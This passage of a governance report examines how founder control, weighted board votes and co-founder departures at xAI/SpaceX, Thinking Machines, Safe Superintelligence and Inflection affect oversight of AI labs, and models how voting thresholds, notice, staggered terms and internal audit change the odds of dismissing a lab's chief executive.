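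SpaceX also limits shareholder proposals. A proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, a group that must include Musk. At Meta, a pension plan got a vote on equal voting rights that showed how unhappy other shareholders were. SpaceX's shareholders will rarely be able to use such a vote to show their directors that they are unhappy.

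A possible merger with Tesla will test how much protection remains. 凤凰网's *SpaceX与特斯拉合并谈判由五名董事牵头，估值与换股比例成关键* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that two SpaceX directors, Botha and Glein, and three Tesla directors were leading talks on a deal worth up to $3.5 trillion. The companies judged that none of the five had a direct financial conflict, but all have long-standing ties to Musk.

Texas law lets SpaceX ask a court at the start of such a deal to rule that its negotiators are independent. Anyone who later disputes the ruling needs new facts. Musk could also remove Botha or Glein from the board if he disliked how they negotiated.

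Tesla's shareholders may have more say over xAI's next owner than SpaceX's public shareholders do. The deal needs the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, and the two sides had not settled its terms by early December (EconoTimes, *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*, 2026). Musk owned only about 20% of Tesla in late 2025.

### Eleven co-founders, all gone

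Musk recruited eleven co-founders for xAI, and none of them still works there. Eight left between January and March 2026, according to Telecomlive's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs*.

| When they left | Co-founders |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy |
| Later in 2025 | Igor Babuschkin |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang |
| 9–10 February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba |
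| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang |
| Late March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen |

Wu and Ba announced their departures within 24 hours of each other, a week after SpaceX bought xAI (Small, *Half of Elon Musk’s xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*, 2026). Musk then reorganised the staff into four groups (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). One was Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-March the departures had stalled that project and about a dozen senior engineers had also left.

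The last co-founders to leave were Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and Nordeen, whose last day was 27 March. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that xAI was valued at $250 billion when SpaceX bought it less than two months earlier. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the sale, some of whom were laid off or fired.

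### Stability only at the top

xAI is the most resilient of the large AI companies if resilience means only keeping the same leader. Musk has run it from the beginning, and no group of directors can remove him as four OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman. But much of the knowledge about a lab's models is held only by the people who built them, and the lab can lose it when they leave. A new head of pretraining may not know why the previous one rejected a method, or which test results the team had learned not to trust.

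Frequent leadership changes below Musk also make promises harder to keep. If a departing research leader had agreed to delay a model until it passed a certain test, the successor might not know about the agreement or feel bound by it. Musk could insist on keeping the agreement, but he also runs Tesla and several other companies, and SpaceX acknowledges that he does not devote his full time to the company.

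Musk says xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". He may be right, and a leader who can replace a weak team in weeks has an advantage over one who must first persuade a divided board. But Musk chose the original team, and only he has the power to decide whether the team or its leader was at fault. A board with power over him could at least have asked the eleven why they were leaving before it accepted his explanation.

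The departures also show a limit to staff influence. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave all at once, and the directors gave in. xAI's staff left a few at a time over about two years, and the company dismissed some of them. Their departures slowed some of xAI's work but never put Musk's position at risk.

Musk's control therefore prevents his surprise dismissal but makes most other abrupt reversals easier. He could close the laboratory, abandon a safety policy or move projects elsewhere without having to win a contested vote. SpaceX's charter also lets him take certain business opportunities to his other companies without offering them to SpaceX first.

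### Why SpaceX chose this structure, and who objected

SpaceX told investors that Musk's leadership, vision and expertise were "critical" to its technology and strategy. It also argued that its takeover defences would make hostile bidders negotiate with the board, which could lead to better terms. The company plans to launch data centres into orbit, perhaps as early as 2028, and impatient shareholders might cancel the project after its first failures. SpaceX's only comment on having Musk as both chairman and chief executive was that its board considered the arrangement "appropriate at this time".

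Those arguments support giving Musk some extra votes, but they do not explain why the board cannot dismiss him. His 82% of the votes already protected him from a takeover and enabled him to replace directors who turned against him.

Musk described a more modest goal for Tesla in early 2024, when he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He had about 13% of Tesla then, so he may have been asking for what he thought its shareholders would accept.

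Before the offering, officials who oversee public pension funds objected in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, warned in its own letter, CII (2026), that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice even as their financial stake grew. SpaceX still sold the shares without having to change the structure.

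In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) wrote that many investors see Musk's freedom from constraints as a benefit, but that even his most fervent admirers should worry about it. One reason is that confidence in Musk as he is now does not extend to Musk in twenty years, or to whoever inherits his shares. Another is that his interests at SpaceX and Tesla can conflict, and his talent does not determine which company he will favour.

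### If Musk died or left

SpaceX warned investors about the risk of losing Musk without naming a successor. The company said that the search for one "could be lengthy and uncertain" and that it has no insurance on his life. Shotwell, who has been president since 2008, could probably take over the rocket business quickly. The most obvious candidates to lead the AI laboratory were its eleven co-founders, who have all left.

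What happens to Musk's votes depends on how he leaves. If he resigned but kept his shares, he would still choose the whole board, and the new chief executive would be in much the same position as Sundar Pichai at Alphabet. The rule against dismissal by the board names Musk, so it would not protect his successor.

If Musk died, his Class B shares could keep their ten votes each. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when they change hands, but SpaceX makes exceptions for family members, certain trusts and estate planning. One revocable trust, with Musk as trustee, holds about two-thirds of the Class B shares and 60% of all votes. If its shares stay together, the next trustee could elect every director, and SpaceX's public shareholders do not know who that trustee would be.

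If the trust instead divided its shares among several heirs, control would depend on whether they agreed. Heirs can disagree badly, as the Demoulas family did over Market Basket.

A long illness could be harder to manage than a death. Even if Musk were unable to work, the directors could not remove him on their own. Removal would require a vote of the Class B shares, most of which he controls as a trustee, so a replacement trustee would have to take over first. How soon that could happen depends on the terms of the trust.

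If Musk or his heirs sold all their Class B shares to outsiders, those shares would become Class A, but the remaining Class B holders would still elect 51% of the board, because that right lasts as long as any Class B share exists. At the time of the offering, people other than Musk held about 480 million Class B shares, less than 4% of the company. Holders of a majority of those shares, about 2% of SpaceX, could then elect five of the nine directors and take control of the AI laboratory.

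## Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence: weighted votes and departing founders

Mira Murati reportedly has more votes on the board of her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, than all its other directors combined. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control their boards through their shares, but Murati can win a board vote without replacing any directors. Four of the company's six co-founders still left for Meta or OpenAI between autumn 2025 and July 2026. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory Ilya Sutskever started after he left OpenAI, also lost its chief executive to Meta.

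### One vote that outweighs the rest

In spring 2025 Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was raising about $2 billion for Thinking Machines from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The terms gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one, The Information reported, citing documents shared with potential investors. By June she had secured nearly all of the money at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025).

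Under that formula, adding directors does not end Murati's majority, because she always has one more vote than the other directors combined. She has three votes to their two on a board of three, and nine to their eight on a board of nine.

| Directors | Votes of all the others | Murati's votes | Her share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
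| 15 | 14 | 15 | 52% |

Her share of the votes falls toward half as the board grows but always stays above it. If she instead had three votes regardless of the board's size, she would control a board of three, but on a board of nine she would have three of 11 votes and need three allies for a majority.

Delaware's default rules would strengthen Murati's position further. When directors have unequal votes, the law counts votes rather than directors, both for the quorum and for the result. Murati would then be a quorum by herself. The other directors could never form one without her, so they could not act in her absence the way four directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. She would still have to give them fair notice of a special meeting, and she could act in writing without a meeting only if every director signed.

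In a later article, The Information described the arrangement as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their pay. A veto would let Murati block motions, but she would need more than half the votes to pass them alone. Either power would prevent the board from dismissing her against her will. Lawyers told the publication that this much control was unprecedented, though Greg Sands, an investor at Costanoa Ventures, had recently seen something similar at a defence start-up.

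Another investor complained that the structure "invalidates the core function of the board", according to Fortune (2025). The complaint is right about oversight, because a board that cannot dismiss the chief executive has lost its main means of correcting one. The board also loses much of the benefit of group decisions, because if one director's vote always prevails, the board is right only as often as that director. The other directors can help only as advisers, by changing Murati's mind, but good directors would still be worth having for that purpose.

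Murati's experience at OpenAI may help explain why she wanted the protection. In November 2023 its directors made her interim chief executive on a Friday and replaced her that Sunday. In her first public appearance in 18 months, she reflected on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks, as Dina (2026) reports in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*. A founder can want stronger checks on the industry and still distrust small boards. But at Thinking Machines, a check on Murati would have to come from someone other than the directors.

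### The shareholders behind the vote

Murati can use her extra votes only while she is a director, and shareholders normally choose the directors. Fortune reported that the founding team's shares carry 100 times the votes of other shares. If one group held all the 100-vote shares, it would need about 1% of the company for a majority of the votes, compared with about 9% at Meta and Alphabet, where the equivalent shares carry ten votes each.

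The founders' extra votes protect Murati as long as enough of the founding team supports her, but many of its members no longer work at Thinking Machines. If those who left kept their extra votes, employees of OpenAI and Meta could help elect a competitor's directors. If the extra votes lapse when a founder leaves, each departure gives the remaining founders a larger share of the vote. Murati's colleagues may also have promised to vote as she does, which would make their departures matter less.

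Her own departure would raise a similar problem. If the weighted vote belongs to her personally, control would pass from one person to a board whose directors have equal votes. Those directors would then have to choose a chief executive without ever having had to settle a serious disagreement by voting. If the weighted vote comes with the job, her successor would inherit control of the board, which would make the choice of successor even more important.

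### Four co-founders in ten months

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Autumn 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI, then Meta |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Mark Zuckerberg reportedly tried to buy Thinking Machines in 2025 and, after Murati refused, approached more than a dozen of its employees. Tulloch turned him down at first but joined Meta that autumn. Marc Andreessen, whose firm led the investment in Thinking Machines, is also a Meta director. He therefore had an interest in both companies, though there is no sign that he played a part in Tulloch's move.

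The January departures were much more disorderly. At a staff meeting, Murati announced that she had fired Zoph, the chief technology officer, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended, which reportedly surprised her (The Decoder). The same day, OpenAI announced that it had rehired all three, according to Fortune (2026).

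eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the moves had been in planning for weeks. If so, Zoph was probably about to leave anyway, which makes his dismissal look less decisive. Murati replaced him with Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models.

The accounts describe Zoph's dismissal as Murati's decision, not the board's. Her vote reportedly covers decisions such as firing executives, so the other directors could have asked for her evidence but not overruled her. They also could not have acted on doubts about Murati herself. The Decoder reported growing questions about investors' confidence in her and said a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation might be in danger. An ordinary board would at least have had to consider whether she should stay.

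Weng wrote in her farewell letter that she was leaving because the sustained pressure had become more than her body could bear, and that she hoped her next job would not be as a co-founder, according to Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026). Her last day was 28 July. Within days she was back at OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026).

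That left Murati and John Schulman as the only co-founders still at the company. By Huxiu's count, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left. By late August, Metz, whom OpenAI had rehired, had left for Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

A weighted vote could make departures more likely. On an ordinary board, a co-founder who thinks the chief executive is making a mistake can try to persuade a majority of the directors. At Thinking Machines, Murati's vote decides the matter, so a co-founder who cannot change her mind has to accept her decision or leave. It is not known whether any of the four left for this reason. Weng said she left because of her health, and competitors were offering AI researchers enormous sums regardless of board structure.

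### What Thinking Machines has left

After losing three co-founders, the company still finished a large model that it had trained from scratch. It released the model in July 2026, less than two weeks before Weng announced her departure, and anyone can download and modify it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model, which has 975 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses 41 billion of them at a time.

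Investors have not given up either. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The estimate soon rose to between $5 billion and $6 billion. That figure came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its investors about the talks, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. As an existing shareholder, Andreessen Horowitz gains from a high valuation, so the figure deserves some caution until the deal closes. In early November the company was still preparing the round, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

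A valuation of $40 billion would be more than three times Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation in January 2026, though less than the $50 billion the company had hoped for then. This is some evidence that keeping Murati in charge through the January crisis did not ruin the business, but it can't show whether a different leader would have kept more of the founders.

About half of the new money would come from the chipmaker Nvidia, which had already made what Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called a significant investment. In March the two companies agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation computing systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia would then be a large shareholder and the main supplier of the equipment the laboratory needs to train models. Murati can outvote any director Nvidia might put on the board, but she could not easily replace its chips. Microsoft was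 in a similar position at OpenAI in 2023, although it had no vote on the board.

### Safe Superintelligence: the chief executive said yes

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Gross was chief executive. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and said its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

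In 2025, Meta offered to buy SSI, which investors valued at about $32 billion, but Sutskever refused. Meta then recruited Gross, who left SSI at the end of June and joined Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Meta also invested in the partnerships of NFDG, the venture firm Gross ran with Nat Friedman, another Meta recruit. In early July, Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive and Levy was president. He later said that Gross was the only person who had left SSI for Meta.

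The offer to buy SSI would normally have required the consent of its board and shareholders, while the offer to hire its chief executive, Gross, required only his. A larger board, or one with a stricter rule on sales, would have protected SSI from being bought, but it would not have stopped Gross from leaving.

SSI coped because Sutskever, the person who mattered most to its research, stayed and could take over within days. The research was his reason for founding the company, and probably most investors' reason for funding it. But the company now depends on him more than it did under two leaders. If Meta or anyone else recruited him, Levy would be the only founder left.

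SSI is a private company and does not publish an annual proxy statement as Meta and Alphabet do, so outsiders lack the usual way to find out how many directors it would take to dismiss Sutskever, or whether he has special votes like Murati's. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and might be close to unveiling its first product. Like Thinking Machines, it is getting Nvidia's newest systems (*Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). SSI would still have its money and computers if Sutskever left, but even if an ordinary majority of directors could dismiss him, they would struggle to find anyone whom investors trusted as much to use them.

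### Hiring the people instead of buying the company

Meta hired one leader from SSI, whereas in March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, an AI start-up that Reid Hoffman had co-founded. The hires included Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, but Microsoft did not buy the company.

Instead, Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for a licence to use Inflection's models and $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors had valued Inflection at $4 billion the year before, so Microsoft got the leaders, most of the staff and the use of the technology for about a sixth of that valuation.

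Inflection's board still had a say, because the company had to agree to license its technology, but its bargaining position was weak. California, where Inflection was based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the leaders had decided to leave, the directors could accept the licensing money or risk losing them for nothing. Shareholders have even less influence over such a deal, because a licence that lets the company keep using its own technology, unlike a sale, usually doesn't need their vote.

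If Inflection had needed the consent of eight out of nine directors to sell itself, two opponents could have blocked a takeover, but they could not have made Suleyman stay. After he left, the remaining directors appointed a new chief executive. The board kept all its formal powers, but the company switched from building a chatbot for the public to selling AI services to businesses.

The deal was not necessarily bad for Inflection's owners. Investors reportedly got their money back with a modest profit, and the company might have struggled to afford the computing power it needed to compete. Hoffman said investors would do well, but he had a conflict of interest because he was also a Microsoft director. Such conflicts are a reason to want directors with no stake in the buyer when a board has to judge an offer like this quickly.

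Regulators can treat such a deal as a merger even if it is not structured as one. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. The authority was assessing the effect on competition, so a similar review would not protect a safety promise that a laboratory's leaders left behind when they moved.

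The number of people who leave at once matters a great deal. Thinking Machines lost about a third of its founding staff over many months and still released a model, because enough people who knew how to build one stayed. Inflection lost most of its staff together, as OpenAI would have if its employees had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft. Pay that vests over several years can slow such a move, but a rich competitor can compensate employees for what they would lose. Spreading knowledge across a larger team leaves the board with people who can continue the work after the founders have gone.

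## Rules that make a sudden reversal harder

Boards can make it harder for a few directors to dismiss a leader or drop a commitment. A company can require more votes, more notice or an outsider's agreement for these decisions, and it can protect directors from losing their seats. Each of these rules can also keep a bad leader in place, and most have gaps that a determined majority can use. Boards also cannot stop researchers from leaving for a competitor.

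### How many votes a dismissal should take

Suppose each director judges independently, with a 30% chance of favouring dismissal if the chief executive should stay and a 70% chance if the chief executive should go. A board of six that needs four votes will wrongly dismiss the chief executive if at least four directors make the same mistake. There are 15 ways to choose four directors out of six, so the chance that exactly four are wrong is 15 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7², or about 6%. Adding the chances that five or six are wrong brings the total to about 7%.

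The last two columns of the table assume that, on half of all questions, the directors all vote according to one shared briefing, which is right 70% of the time.

| Votes needed | Wrongful dismissal | Rightful dismissal | Wrongful, shared briefing on half | Rightful, shared briefing on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 7% | 74% | 19% | 72% |
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| 6 of 9 | 3% | 73% | 16% | 71% |
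| 6 of 10 | 5% | 85% | 17% | 77% |
| 6 of 8 | 1% | 55% | 16% | 63% |

Expanding the board from six directors to nine makes a wrongful dismissal more likely, even though a dismissal then takes five votes rather than four. The expansion adds three directors who could vote for dismissal but raises the number of votes required by only one. For the same reason, the larger board is much more likely to remove a leader who should go.

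Requiring six votes out of nine restores the two-thirds share. Wrongful dismissals then fall to less than half the rate on the six-member board, and rightful ones stay about the same. A board of ten with a simple majority makes fewer wrongful dismissals and more rightful ones than the board of six.

On a board of nine, requiring six votes instead of five to dismiss a leader prevents about 7 wrongful dismissals in every 100 cases where the leader should stay, but it also prevents about 17 rightful ones in every 100 cases where the leader should go. If the two situations are equally common, the stricter rule reduces harm overall only if a wrongful dismissal does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as keeping a bad leader.

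The last row matches OpenAI Group's current rule, under which six of its eight outside directors must agree. On these assumptions, the rule almost eliminates wrongful dismissals, but when the board should dismiss a leader, it fails to do so 45% of the time.

All these figures are less reliable when directors rely on a shared briefing. If every director believes the same misleading report, they all vote the same way and no voting threshold can stop them. The chance of a wrongful dismissal is then between 16% and 20% under every rule in the table, so checking the evidence would help more than requiring another vote.

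If the chief executive holds one of six board seats and always votes against their own dismissal, four of the other five directors must agree to remove them, and the chance of a rightful dismissal drops from 74% to 53%.

Nobody knows how often boards make the right decision when they dismiss executives. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that many dismissals never become public, so the famous cases are a poor guide.

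### Supermajorities and empty seats

A supermajority rule has to specify whether the threshold is based on the directors in office or only those who attend the meeting. Two-thirds of those attending can be far fewer people than two-thirds of those in office. The chipmaker Nvidia requires an ordinary majority to dismiss an executive, but counts it from all directors in office, according to IANS's *Nvidia board can remove Jensen Huang as CEO without criminal finding* (2026), so poor attendance does not reduce the number of votes needed.

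A rule that six of nine directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive also needs protection from repeal. If a simple majority can change the bylaws, five directors can repeal the rule and dismiss the chief executive on the same day. Requiring six votes to repeal the rule prevents this.

Governance organisations mostly see supermajority rules as a way to entrench management. Just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had one in 2024, according to figures cited by Shopifreaks. An AI company has a better case than most for requiring more votes to abandon a safety commitment, but that does not necessarily justify protecting its chief executive's job in the same way.

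Vacancies can undo a careful voting rule. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed the nonprofit to have as few as one director and set no deadline for filling an empty seat. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that expelling Helen Toner would have given Sam Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. In Gwern's view, both sides understood this, which is why they could not agree on new directors.

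A company can fix the number of board seats and count the vacant ones when it calculates a majority. A nine-seat board would then always need five votes, even with only six directors in office. But without a deadline for filling vacancies, a chief executive could make dismissal less likely by keeping seats empty. In the model above, a rightful dismissal would get the required five votes 90% of the time with nine directors, but only 42% of the time with six.

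There needs to be a consequence if the board misses the deadline for filling a vacant seat. If the board loses its power to act when it has too few members, a single director can paralyse it by resigning. A safer rule would let an outsider, such as a court or a trust, choose a temporary director from a list the board agreed on earlier. The board could still get around the rule by filling the seat on time with somebody's friend, so the list should come from people who do not report to the chief executive.

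### Notice, attendance and a second vote

Advance notice gives the accused leader a chance to answer and the other directors time to find mistakes. To be useful, the notice has to state that the board will consider dismissal. The requirement also has to cover regular meetings, special meetings and written consents, or directors can use whichever procedure needs no notice.

Altman had almost no warning in 2023. He joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Ilya Sutskever told him he was fired and the announcement was about to go out, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). But several days' notice can let a leader pressure wavering directors, hide evidence or, if he controls the shares, replace the board.

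Requiring every director to attend is riskier, because any director can then block a decision by not attending. If a company wants full attendance, it can still let the meeting go ahead two days later with whoever comes if someone is absent the first time.

A better compromise might let a majority suspend the chief executive immediately but require a second vote, perhaps two weeks later, for dismissal. Between the votes, the chief executive would answer the accusations in writing, and someone outside the dispute would interview the witnesses. Market Basket's directors did something similar when they suspended Arthur Demoulas a little over three months before they fired him. At an AI laboratory, though, competitors could use even two weeks of uncertainty to recruit its staff.

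### Staggered terms and removal only for cause

Staggered terms slow down shareholders who want to replace the board, but they do not stop sitting directors from dismissing the chief executive immediately. They can make such a dismissal last longer, because shareholders who oppose it cannot quickly replace the directors who voted for it.

A staggered board gives stronger protection when shareholders can remove directors only for cause. Bebchuk and Cohen's 2003 draft *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* lists three ways around a staggered board. Shareholders may be able to remove directors without cause, create new seats and fill them, or repeal the staggered terms if the terms are set in the bylaws rather than the certificate of incorporation.

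If Meta closed all three routes and staggered its board today, Mark Zuckerberg could not replace a majority of its directors on the day they dismissed him. He would normally have to win two annual elections first. Under Meta's current rules, the board will become staggered only after his special shares lose their majority of the votes, when the directors will no longer need protection from him.

Staggered boards are especially effective against hostile takeovers when a company also has a poison pill. The pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy stock cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a limit, often 10% or 15%, which makes the takeover too expensive. To remove the pill, the bidder has to replace most of the directors. Research found that 64% of target companies with an effective staggered board were still independent a year after a hostile bid, compared with 31% of those without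 one.

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this protection is good for companies. Bebchuk and Cohen's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q. The study covered the S&P 500 and other significant companies from 1995 to 2002, according to NBER's 2005 summary of the paper. In a 2003 draft, which used slightly earlier data, Bebchuk and Cohen estimated the typical loss at about 6% of market value.

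The loss appeared only where the staggered terms were in the certificate, which shareholders cannot change without the board. Staggered terms in the bylaws give a board the same continuity but less protection from removal, so the finding suggests that the protection caused the loss. However, only about a tenth of staggered boards had their terms in the bylaws.

Weak companies may also be more likely to adopt staggered boards. To address this, Bebchuk and Cohen identified the companies that already had one in 1990. Those companies were worth less in 1995–2002 than companies without one, even after the researchers controlled for 1990 value.

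*Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards, and reached a different conclusion. Its data ran from 1978 to 2015, which matters because few companies made either change between 1995 and 2002. The study found no sign that staggered boards reduced value. They were associated with higher value at innovative companies and at those that depended heavily on large customers or partners.

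An earlier version, Cremers, Litov and Sepe's *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (2014), reports that in data up to 2011, Tobin's Q rose by about 3% in the year a company adopted a staggered board and by 7.4% over the next four years. Companies with low value were also more likely to adopt one, which could explain why a simple comparison makes staggered boards look harmful.

In a further test, the researchers used a 1990 Massachusetts law that made staggered boards the default, and hard to avoid, for companies incorporated there. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that those companies rose in value more than similar companies elsewhere. It suggests that customers and partners invest more in a relationship when a takeover is less likely to end it.

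In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon tested both methods on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, and neither result held up. The loss became statistically insignificant once they accounted for other takeover defences and similar rules. The gain disappeared when they split the years into two periods, because the original method relies on a company's hidden characteristics staying the same for decades. They concluded that staggered boards help some companies and harm others, with no significant effect on average.

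In the 2014 version of their paper, Cremers and colleagues found that companies with staggered boards were no less likely to force out their chief executives, and no less responsive to poor performance. This may be the more useful finding for an AI company. Staggered terms seem to protect directors without making them noticeably more lenient with management. However, the evidence comes from ordinary companies, few of which had a founder as powerful as Zuckerberg.

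Protection from removal without cause suits directors better than chief executives. At Nvidia, removing a director without cause takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, but a majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive for any reason. Directors there can therefore challenge management with less fear of losing their seats.

A board that had to prove misconduct before dismissing a chief executive might have to keep one who was honest but bad at the job. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Elon Musk, said a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. A chief executive can fail to advance the mission without doing anything a court would recognise as cause.

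### Asking someone outside

A company can also require an outsider's consent, which protects a commitment even if every director changes their mind. The choice of outsider matters more than the rule. Microsoft had no such power over OpenAI in 2023 (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). A veto for Microsoft would have made Altman's dismissal harder, but it would also have given an investor power over a board that existed partly to resist investors.

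Regulators have less to gain financially, but they may lack the time or knowledge to decide quickly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware get 21 days' notice of the largest changes at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate those changes. Senior executives must also be available to meet them at least every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The regulators should therefore already know something about the company if a crisis occurs.

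Requiring an outsider's consent works best for slow decisions with lasting effects, such as giving up control of the company or weakening a safety policy. It works poorly for dismissals, where a board may need to act before a leader can destroy evidence or remove the directors. It also works poorly for emergency safety measures, because nobody should need an outsider's permission to stop a dangerous model.

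### A plan for the next day

A written succession plan makes a dismissal less likely to be reversed, though it does not change the number of votes needed. It should name an interim chief executive who has agreed to serve and to defend the decision. It should also specify who will speak to employees, investors and suppliers of computing power, and who will take over access to important systems.

OpenAI had three chief executives in three days in November 2023. Nvidia's change three years later was much more orderly, at least at the start. Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect on 12 November 2026. Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive in the same announcement, and the board began looking for a successor inside and outside the company. Nvidia did not say why Huang left.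 Because he had resigned, Kress did not have to defend a disputed dismissal, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI.

Succession plans can also backfire. A chief executive who writes the plan can name a loyal deputy, who might hand the job back at the first opportunity. A named successor also stands to gain from any accusations against the current leader. The outside directors should therefore write the plan and not rely on the named successor as their main witness.

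### OpenAI's 2023 board under different rules

The table applies each rule on its own to the board that dismissed Altman, which had three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders.

| Rule | Likely effect in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of directors in office | None, since four of six is enough |
| Three-quarters of directors in office | The motion fails, because it needs five votes |
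| Two-thirds of the directors who are not employees | Two of the three outsiders can dismiss Altman without Sutskever |
| A majority of nine fixed seats, including empty ones | The motion fails, because it needs five votes |
| Notice of the motion to every director | Altman has time to answer, and to lobby Sutskever |
| Full attendance | Altman or Brockman can block the vote by staying away |
| Staggered terms | None |
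| Removal of directors only for cause | Altman and Brockman may keep their board seats, but Altman can still lose his job |
| Microsoft's consent | Microsoft probably refuses |
| A second vote a week later | The motion probably fails 3–3 after Sutskever changes sides |

The third row shows how much a rule's effect depends on who is on the board. OpenAI Group now uses that formula to make dismissal harder, which works with its eight outside directors but would have made dismissal easier on the 2023 board, which had only three.

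A three-quarters voting rule in OpenAI's bylaws might not have stopped the four directors who removed Sam Altman in 2023. The 2016 version of the bylaws let the directors, acting as the nonprofit's members, change them by a majority vote in writing and without notice. The four could have repealed the rule and then removed him by an ordinary majority.

A rule that directors could be removed only for cause might have helped most before the crisis. Toner and Adam D'Angelo would have had less reason to fear losing their seats over an article or a disputed conflict of interest. The outsiders would then have had less reason to act while they still had the votes. A deadline for filling vacancies would have helped similarly if both sides had trusted whoever made the appointments. Neither rule would have changed Microsoft's offer to hire the staff.

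### Giving the board its own source of information

Voting rules cannot correct bad information, so some reformers have focused on what directors know. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI companies set up internal audit teams, which are common in banking and at large listed companies. Such a team checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board rather than to senior management.

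Auditors call the usual arrangement for managing risk the Three Lines Model. The people who build and sell products are the first line and manage the risks they create. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance are the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of the other two. It can also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

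An audit team could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. Tasha McCauley said Altman had wrongly told them that an internal safety board had approved changes to GPT-4. An auditor with access to the approval records could have checked his statement without relying on Altman or a colleague who disliked his management. An audit team could also give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee the investigators it appears to lack.

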